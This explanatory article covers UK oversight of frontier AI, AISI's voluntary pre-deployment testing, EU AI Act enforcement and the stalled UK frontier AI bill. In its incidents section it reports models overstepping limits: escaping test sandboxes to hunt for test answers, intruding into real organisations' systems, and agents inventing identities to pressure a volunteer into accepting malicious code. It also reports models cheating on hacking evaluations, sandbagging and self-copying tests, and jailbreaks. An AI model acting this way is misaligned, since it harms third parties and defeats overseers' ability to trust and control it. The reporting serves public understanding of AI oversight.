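# Voluntary testing or binding law: how the UK and the EU oversee frontier AI after August 2026

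## What did the UK government say in August 2026?

On 3 August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Reuters that Britain would consider regulating advanced AI models if its voluntary system stopped protecting the public. Under that system, developers of the most capable models let the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test new models before release, though no law requires them to. The same developers have legal duties in the EU under the EU AI Act, and on 2 August the European Commission gained powers to enforce them.

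Narayan had held cabinet rank for about two weeks. No AI minister had held that rank before, The Next Web reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted him while abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AI policy until then. The governing Labour party had promised in 2024 a law on the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced one. A remark about regulation from a cabinet minister was bound to attract notice, although Narayan had told MPs much the same thing less than four weeks earlier.

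### The models, the institute and the Act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing data. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make frontier models.

Pre-deployment testing means examining such a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the developer releases it to customers or the public. Testers may check whether the model can break into a computer network on its own or help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon, and whether the developer's filters reliably block such uses. A government can learn from the results what a model can do, but the results do not by themselves give anyone the power to delay its release.

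The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, after the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. According to its official page, AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, and its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The UK government says AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment and that its findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, and has no power to keep a model off the market.

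The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for AI across the Union. Among other things, developers of the most advanced models must tell the Commission when they are building one, and assess and reduce its large-scale risks.

Like many others that week, Reuters' account of the Narayan interview wrongly said that the AI Act "came into force" on Sunday 2 August 2026. The Act entered into force two years earlier, on 1 August 2024, as the European Commission noted in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). The confusion comes from the difference in EU law between "entry into force", which often only starts a transition period, and "application", the later date from which a rule binds people, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains. The AI Act has several dates of application. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of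 the EU AI Act*, the first bans apply from February 2025, the duties of general-purpose model developers from August 2025, and the rules for high-risk systems only from December 2027 and August 2028. The same timeline says that most of the Act's rules "come into force" in August 2026, which probably added to the confusion.

On 2 August 2026, new transparency rules started to apply, for instance on labelling deepfakes, and enforcement began against developers of general-purpose models, who had already been under legal duties for a year. The European Commission could now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, impose fines and, as the most severe measure, have a model withdrawn. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because its AI Office would continue its technical talks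 with developers and use the new powers where talks were not enough.

### The interview of 3 August

Paul Sandle of Reuters reported that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing before deployment no longer proved sufficient to protect the public, and others repeated his wording. The minister, Narayan, put it more loosely, saying that "if the right mechanism and lever changes in time", and if it then "feels like regulation might be a way" to protect people, the government would "of course" look at it. Ministers would judge whether both conditions were met, and even then the government would be committed only to considering regulation.

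Narayan also told Sandle that the priority was protecting the public, and that the focus was on outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". The mechanism here is the legal basis for testing, either a voluntary agreement or a statute. On this view, a law is worth passing only if it would protect people better than the existing agreements, which the government thinks are working well.

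As evidence, Narayan said that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. The minister said the United States was the only other country with such access and called Britain's position "really, really unique". The claim does not cover Chinese models, and Sandle's article does not name the exceptions implied by "almost every". It is also unclear from the claim how long testers have with a model or what happens if they find a problem.

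This was a soft warning to AI companies. Narayan did not say what would show that the voluntary system had failed, such as a company refusing access, a certain level of harm, or a release against AISI's advice. There was no review date or mention of a draft bill, and the quoted remarks did not indicate what a law would require. Some of the coverage went further. ITPro's *Reports*, published the next day, said the minister would consider regulation "to force testing before deployment", which was more definite than anything Sandle quoted. The law firm TLT (2026) told its clients that Narayan had put frontier models "on notice". eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), published on 6 August, was more restrained, reporting that Britain had announced no mandatory testing and had not committed to replacing the voluntary system. That reading has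 held up better. In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory testing outright, as Business Quarter reported in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Narayan sounded firmer in remarks to the *Financial Times* that TLT's summary includes. The minister rejected "tech boosterism" and promised to use regulation against the "material risks" of AI to jobs, national security and economic sovereignty. The national security risks could well include those from frontier models. But in TLT's account, the legislation Narayan hinted at would stop important AI companies from being sold abroad, alongside procurement rules favouring British hardware. These are industrial policies, and a government could pursue them all without changing how AISI gets its models.

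### What Narayan had told Parliament

The government had taken a similar position earlier in the year. On 25 February 2026 Narayan, then a junior minister, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. According to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti observed that Britain has a prior approval regime for medicines but none for AI. Narayan did not dispute this, but replied that AI was more like the internet than like a medicine, and that most British regulators check whether a product complies with the law after its release. The minister added that AISI supplied an understanding of the models beforehand, and that the combination seemed "an appropriate starting position".

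The MP Chi Onwurah then asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. She had in mind a December 2025 report that AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Narayan answered that AISI's access to models before deployment was unparalleled, and that there was "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform". Narayan also offered to keep the question under review.

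By the summer the tone had changed a little. At the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session of 8 July, the MP Charlie Maynard argued for a statute. Maynard said AISI could not force any company to hand over a model, so Britain depended on the "good graces" of the Americans. Narayan replied that, as far as the minister knew, no country outside the United States had pre-deployment access because a law required it. Narayan added that Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, including all their recent core frontier models, and that it had gained this access by building expertise that companies found worth working with. Narayan was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing, which "at some point might be a helpful improvement", but said any change would have to be judged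 by whether it kept the access Britain already had.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want a law, and the argument has some force. Narayan told the MPs that none of the three companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. If so, a British statute would have less power over them than an American one. The point is weakest for Google DeepMind, because many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models work in King's Cross in London, as Narayan had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February. The minister's first fact, about access required by law, was also soon out of date. Twenty-five days after the hearing, the European Commission's legal power to request access to models for evaluation began to apply. That power is statutory, though it is not the same as routine testing before release.

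When Maynard pressed Narayan on how thorough some recent tests had been, the minister disputed the criticism but called Britain's ability to see the models "very tenuous", and said it came from capability rather than law. Narayan meant this as a reason not to disturb the arrangement, but it could equally be a reason to secure that access by law, since a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement with few consequences. The choice depends on whether a legal duty would make the companies more reliable partners or drive them to keep their models away from Britain, and Narayan gave the committee no evidence on that point.

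Maynard then asked whether Britain could at least stop a dangerous model from being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan said, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download. Narayan argued that the country therefore had to become resilient rather than count on containment.

The three statements show a modest shift, from no reason to change in February, to not ruling out legislation in July, to a readiness to look at it in August. Most of this shift had happened by 8 July, before the first of a run of alarming incidents at AI companies became public on 21 July. Commentators tended to treat the August interview as a response to those incidents. The incidents drew attention to the August remark, but they can hardly explain a position that Narayan had already taken.

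### The incidents behind the interview

All the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own towards a goal such as finding hidden data on a simulated network. Testers often switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the model can do.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI later said it had never intended to release.

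The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of those runs, the earliest from April, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' prompts stated that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The evidence for that is mixed, since one model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

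Sandle cited these disclosures as having renewed the debate about oversight. On Tuesday 4 August, the day after the interview appeared, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) revealed a third case, this one inside the British government. AISI's own tests had gone wrong between 25 and 28 July. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused.

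AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. It cautioned that the models ran in a configuration the public cannot buy, and that some faulty task instructions led the agents to believe there was no legitimate solution. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Still, it had not previously seen this kind of deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

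The incidents show that frontier models can do things their makers neither intended nor noticed, which strengthens the case for outside scrutiny. But a rule requiring testing before release would not obviously have prevented any of them. OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released, so the rule would not have required a test. In all three cases the testing itself created the danger, and in the third the tester was a state body, AISI. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its security staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the discovery came three days after the first unsanctioned action.

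## How does Britain's voluntary testing work?

In June 2023, at London Tech Week, then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give the British government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. A wider pledge followed at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Six months after the summit, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that 11 countries and the leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. AISI's earlier *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) is more cautious, stating only that the participants "recognised the importance of collaborating" on such tests. Under either account, no company agreed to hand over every model or to wait for the results before a release. Even so, AISI was reporting by February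 2024 that it had started testing models before deployment.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, dealt with what should happen after a bad test result. Sixteen companies pledged to publish plans for managing severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, and no government can enforce the pledge. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, noted that 27 countries and the EU had recognised that governments also have a role in setting thresholds, and that the institute had begun to work out its own.

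### The agreements

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham has since abolished, signed voluntary memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the three is legally binding, so either side can withdraw without breaking a contract.

Most of the memoranda's contents have little to do with testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) starts with AI tools to help citizens find government information. The one with OpenAI covers data centres and AI for civil servants, and the one with Google DeepMind covers a version of Gemini for schools in England. The government was courting the companies as suppliers and investors while its institute examined their products. The Google DeepMind memorandum includes a safeguard against this conflict of interest, stating that taking part will neither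 help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts.

The passages on AISI are short. Anthropic and the government "will continue their research collaboration" on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed only that their work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the firmest commitment, that the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028, and does not define "priority" or require access before release. The other party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

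None of the three memoranda specifies which models AISI will receive, in what version, how long before release or with which safeguards. They also don't specify who sees the findings or what a developer must do about them. The testing began before the memoranda, so they cannot be its original basis. Google DeepMind has tested its most capable models with AISI since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Each memorandum also leaves any separate, binding agreements between the parties unchanged. AISI and the developers may well have confidentiality contracts, for example, but the terms of any such contracts are not public.

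A partnership with AISI does not necessarily give the institute early access to a company's next model, because some partnerships are more about research than about testing particular products. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a second memorandum, for sharing data and ideas and publishing jointly. One of its first subjects is how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In May 2026 AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announced work on methods for evaluating dangerous abilities and safeguards, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also described the British arrangement as research collaboration. On the same day Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that expressly covers evaluation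 before public release.

### What AISI gets to see

Testers usually send tasks to a model through an interface while it runs on the developer's computers. If they get the same version as the public, its filters will block many dangerous requests, and the testers may underestimate what the model could do for someone who bypassed the filters. If the developer switches the filters off, the testers can measure the model's underlying ability first and the strength of the filters separately. Knowing how the filters work also helps, since AISI has limited time to look for weak points.

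AISI has had this deeper kind of access at least some of the time. In September 2025, AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided details of their safeguards, as well as tools that are not public. The hacking tests that went wrong in July 2026 ran without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. But Britain has no published rule on such access. The American agreements are a little clearer. They provide that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

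The time AISI gets with a model before release is not public either, but its methods suggest how much it needs. In October 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards. The most intensive tier, with outside experts and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model a week before launch therefore leaves time only for the automated tests. AISI called these tiers its "ideal end state" and named tight timelines before deployment as a key difficulty.

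In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan, the minister who replied, declined to say. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and said the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test or on its access to them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Six months later Narayan told MPs that AISI had access to all the recent core frontier models of three companies. That may be true, but Parliament has no list of models and dates to check it against.

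### What AISI tests

AISI does not have the staff to test every model. It picks those likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. It has acknowledged that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

AISI mainly studies hacking, chemistry and biology, loss of human control, and the strength of safeguards. It also studies effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence. The fullest public account of the results is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests.

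To test hacking ability, AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a computer system to find hidden text. A program can score these exercises. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

In biology, AISI tests how much a model would help someone without training. In one study, it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher for people using frontier models than for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect, although producing a workable plan is still well short of succeeding in a laboratory.

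Tests for loss of control measure abilities a model would need to escape supervision, such as copying itself to other computers and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly in a test. Success rates in simplified self-copying tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could also sandbag when told to. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying either spontaneously.

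To test safeguards, specialists try to make a model answer requests that it should refuse. AISI found that, at least for certain kinds of malicious request, one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to bypass as those of another model released six months earlier. Specialists still got every system they tested to answer some requests that it should have refused.

These results are quite uncertain. Better prompting or more computing time can bring out abilities that a first test missed. Models can also cheat by reaching the right answer in a way the testers did not intend, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding this in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Outsiders have trouble judging how well AISI handles such problems, because it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. AISI has never offered safety certificates, and in 2024 it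 wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that the goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'".

### Who learns the results

The developer gets feedback and suggestions for reducing the risks. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament, in another answer published on Parallel Parliament, that AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Narayan gave no examples, but two companies have provided some support for the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts in September 2025 of how government testers had helped them find and fix weaknesses.

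AISI briefs ministers and shares what it learns with regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees online safety. In November 2026, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks of advanced AI, and he asked it to publish the letter, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Such briefings do not normally become public.

AISI publishes only some of its results, leaving out commercial secrets and material that could help an attacker. It sometimes reports on a single named model. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and described both as pre-deployment. AISI has also published unfavourable findings: in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than the company's earlier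 models had. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly pools results and is not intended to compare developers. Outsiders can learn a lot from these publications about the direction of AI, but they cannot work out which models were released untested.

### What happens if AISI finds a serious problem

If AISI finds a problem, it can tell the developer and propose a remedy. The developer then decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. AISI cannot demand access to a model, delay a release, fine a company or compel it to disclose anything. In its founding statement of method, AISI said in 2024 that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback and was not responsible for release decisions.

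No other British body obviously fills the gap. According to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Baroness Chakrabarti asked in February 2026 which regulators could block an AI system over risks in its design, and Narayan could point only to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That Act sets conditions for letting software make decisions about people, but it would not stop a company from releasing a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Narayan also mentioned one area where the government had decided to spell out developers' criminal liability, the ability of models to create child sexual abuse material. British law can therefore apply to developers, but so far it does so for particular harms.

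The published memoranda have no procedure for a disagreement. The thresholds that AISI began to develop in 2024 were meant to define in advance which test results should trigger action, but no memorandum mentions them. If a developer ignored a warning, the government could still publish the finding, alert hospitals and banks to prepare, or put pressure on the company's leaders. Ministers have been doing some of this in general terms. In October, Narayan told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." In late November, Burnham phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. Companies that care about their reputation, or about selling to the British government, have reasons to listen,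 but they don't have to.

### Staff, money and place in government

AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 technical staff by that May. It has since grown much larger, and the chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has put its annual budget at about £80m.

The government usually measures AISI's output by the number of models it has tested, which it puts at more than 30. Narayan used this figure in April 2026, but AISI had already given it in December 2025, so it was probably out of date. Because the figure also includes models tested after their release, some of which anyone could download, it is a poor indication of how often companies grant early access, though a fair one of AISI's experience.

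Ahead of the autumn 2026 Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for AISI to pay for testing, research and technical standards. The announcement gave no time period for the money, so it cannot be compared directly with the annual budget. The same package included a separate laboratory for using AI against biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200m in credits for their models. Part of the government's defence work will therefore depend on two of the companies whose models it tests. That need not influence AISI, which is a different body, but it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with the two companies.

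AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, in July 2026. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, shows that responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI across the public sector moved with it. The institute is now closer to the Prime Minister, which should make its warnings harder to overlook. It also shares a department with the officials whose job is to increase the government's use of AI. The move did not change its legal powers.

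### An example: Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, shows what voluntary testing can produce when a developer cooperates. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. AISI had received it early, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and published its results within about two weeks of the announcement. The terms of its access, including how long AISI had to test the model and which safeguards were active, are not public.

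AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model tried capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty, five times each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Such tasks test single skills, but a real attack combines many steps, so AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The model had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in each.

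Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of the ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

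The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of an industrial site. AISI warned against being reassured by this failure, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Both simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs. It did not recommend for or against releasing the model, and Anthropic had made that decision itself.

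In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement on "The Last Ones" could partly be luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. A single test before release would have missed this change, which came within about a month and under the same product name. To detect it, AISI needed Anthropic to provide the model a second time.

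## Why has the promised frontier AI bill not appeared?

AISI could test Mythos Preview a second time only because Anthropic chose to provide it. In 2024, Labour promised legally binding rules for the companies that make such models. Nearly two years later, Keir Starmer's government had neither introduced a bill nor launched the consultation meant to precede it.

Ministers never formally withdrew the promise. At different times they said the proposals needed refining, talks on copyright had to finish first, and existing regulators were better placed to deal with AI. Several outside observers suspect that the government also held the bill back for fear of putting off American AI companies and their investment, but official statements support this only indirectly.

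### The Conservatives decide to wait

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, or policy proposal, on regulating AI. It relied on existing regulators, such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, to police the uses of AI in their own fields. The government acknowledged that general-purpose models might not fit this scheme, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). But the government called specific rules for these models "premature" because they might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI.

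Sunak gave a second reason that autumn, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. The prime minister said developers should not be left "marking their own homework", but doubted that a government could legislate sensibly for a technology it did not yet fully understand. The new institute was supposed to provide that understanding. The King's Speech, which lists the bills a government plans for the coming session of Parliament, included no AI bill in November 2023. An MP asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether to expect one that session. She said no, according to a UK Parliament transcript, and pointed to Britain's spending on AI safety and the Bletchley agreement on testing before deployment. From the start, then, ministers also used voluntary testing to answer calls for a law.

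The government's February 2024 response to the white paper consultation went further. It expected that every country would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" in how companies design, develop and deploy the most capable general-purpose systems, but said the existing approach was enough for now. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* says the Conservatives were willing to consider binding measures in certain circumstances but had no plans to introduce them in the short term. Narayan's position in August 2026 was much the same. Even then, some in the technology industry were warning that Britain urgently needed new laws, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*.

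### What Labour promised

Labour attacked this caution in opposition. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man" after Bletchley. In February 2024 he told the BBC that Labour would move "from a voluntary code to a statutory code", under which companies developing powerful AI would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. He argued that politicians had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

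Silicon UK's headline, *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, was stronger than the pledge quoted in the report. Kyle was talking about companies disclosing tests they ran themselves. A law limited to that would have given the government more information about new models, but it would not have given AISI the power to run its own tests or anyone the power to stop a release.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election was firmer in tone but vaguer in content. It promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but did not set out what those companies would have to do. The thousands of businesses that merely use AI would not have been affected. Labour was the first to commit to such rules, but Ritchie and colleagues do not see the promise as a radical break with the Conservatives, who had accepted that binding rules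 would probably come.

The wording softened within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto. Newspapers had predicted an AI bill, but Bird & Bird noted that the long list of planned bills did not include one. On 26 July Kyle, now technology secretary, said the government remained committed to AI legislation. PoliticsHome's opinion article *The stakes are too high* (2025) criticised the government by citing this statement.

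The government gave no reason for leaving the bill off the list. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it may have feared losing foreign investment, especially from American companies that can easily take their money elsewhere. Kyle's remarks as technology secretary lend this some support. Kyle said that the companies were outspending the entire British state on innovation, and that ministers had to treat them with "a sense of statecraft" previously reserved for other countries. Kyle's view of the companies does not prove that anyone postponed the bill because of them.

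Labour also had a strong economic motive to be careful about regulating AI. It had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 while limiting how much it could raise taxes or borrow, and AI offered a way to improve public services without spending much more on them. In January 2025 the government accepted nearly all 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mostly about building computing capacity and using AI more widely. Introducing the plan, Starmer wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", although Labour's manifesto had set no preconditions for regulation.

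### The delays of 2025

Donald Trump returned to the White House that month, with advisers who were hostile to much AI regulation. In February the *Guardian* reported that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 but had put it off to align themselves with the new administration. The report is the most direct evidence that Washington influenced the timing, but it relied on anonymous Labour sources, and no minister confirmed it.

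Two other British decisions that month also suggested alignment with the United States, though neither directly affected the bill. Critch and Luke write in *The UK in the AI regulation debate* that the government "decided to follow the United States" in refusing to sign the closing declaration at the Paris AI summit. When a peer asked in April which words in the declaration Britain had objected to, the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details. AISI took its present name days after the summit, and Ritchie and colleagues think the change may have reflected a wish to match the language of American allies.

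In the same exchange, in April 2025, Vallance gave the clearest official account of the planned law (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said the government remained committed to it. The official reason for the delay was that the government was still refining its proposals so that they would be proportionate and would "incentivise investment and innovation". A consultation would begin "later this year". The bill would not cover anything that existing regulators could handle. It would cover artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and other "new, cutting-edge AI" that affects many fields.

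In the *New Statesman* that June, the academics Jirotka and Grieman (2025) wrote more bluntly that the government's hesitancy "seems borne out of the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". They were interpreting the government's behaviour and cited no inside knowledge.

Meanwhile, a dispute over copyright made any AI bill harder to write. Developers train their models on vast amounts of text, music and images, often without the rights holders' permission. Musicians, authors and publishers wanted developers to ask permission and pay, or at least to disclose which works they had used. Their supporters in the House of Lords pressed for this while Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the government had to promise further talks and progress reports to get the Act passed.

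In June the *Guardian* reported that Kyle now wanted a single "comprehensive" bill covering safety and copyright, which would not be ready until the next session of Parliament. A wider bill might have pleased more people, but it could also be delayed for more reasons. Rules for a few developers could have gone into a short bill. Combined with copyright, those rules would have to wait for the technology and creative industries to settle a dispute that had little to do with dangerous models.

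Despite all this, the government formally continued to promise a bill. On 30 June an MP asked whether it would require AI companies to test models before deployment. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and "deliver on our manifesto commitment", according to Parallel Parliament. Clark cited the "new and amplified risks" of the most advanced systems, but did not say whether testing would be compulsory and gave no date.

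### Liz Kendall and regulation at the point of use

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, and campaigners hoped for a new approach. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and 90% wanted developers to need approval before training frontier models. Supporters of these measures may not care much about them when they vote, but fear of voters is very unlikely to have held the bill back.

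The government became less definite about a bill that autumn. On 17 November the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked when it would publish its consultation and introduce a bill. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, said that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Four months earlier Clark had said that the government would legislate, and in April Vallance had promised the consultation by the end of the year.

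Lloyd also gave a reason, saying it would be premature to decide on the nature or timing of legislation before the talks on copyright were complete. This is the best documentary evidence that the copyright dispute held up AI legislation, but Lloyd was answering a question about whether those talks would lead to a bill. She may have meant only a copyright law, and she did not say that rules on dangerous models had to wait too. Kendall was still reporting to Parliament on the progress of the talks on 15 December (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

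Kendall had already told MPs on 3 December that she did not expect an "overarching" AI bill in the next session (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The government would concentrate on particular problems, such as protecting children online. Politico had reported even earlier that the bill looked very unlikely, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), a newsletter for the public relations industry, which itself described the bill as "scrapped".

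"Overarching" is an odd word for the law that Labour had promised, which would have covered only a handful of companies. Such a narrow law would have fitted Kendall's preference for targeted legislation. A government could consistently reject a general AI act like the EU's and still regulate frontier developers. Kendall's statement did not rule this out, but it gave no sign that anyone was pursuing it.

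Instead of a bill, ministers offered regulation at the point of use. The law applies when somebody uses AI, for instance in a hospital or a bank, and the regulator for that field enforces it. A written answer on Parallel Parliament said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated this way, with AISI studying the security risks of frontier models. It added that the government would "not hesitate to act" if the evidence showed that more was needed. In January 2026 the government asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

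There is a good case for most of this. The medicines regulator knows more about drug interactions than a new AI regulator would, and a company that uses a chatbot to sort its post does not need a licence to do so. But "vast majority" implies that a minority of systems need something else, and frontier models are the obvious candidates. If a frontier model can break into company networks, the danger exists as soon as the developer has built it, before any hospital or bank uses it.

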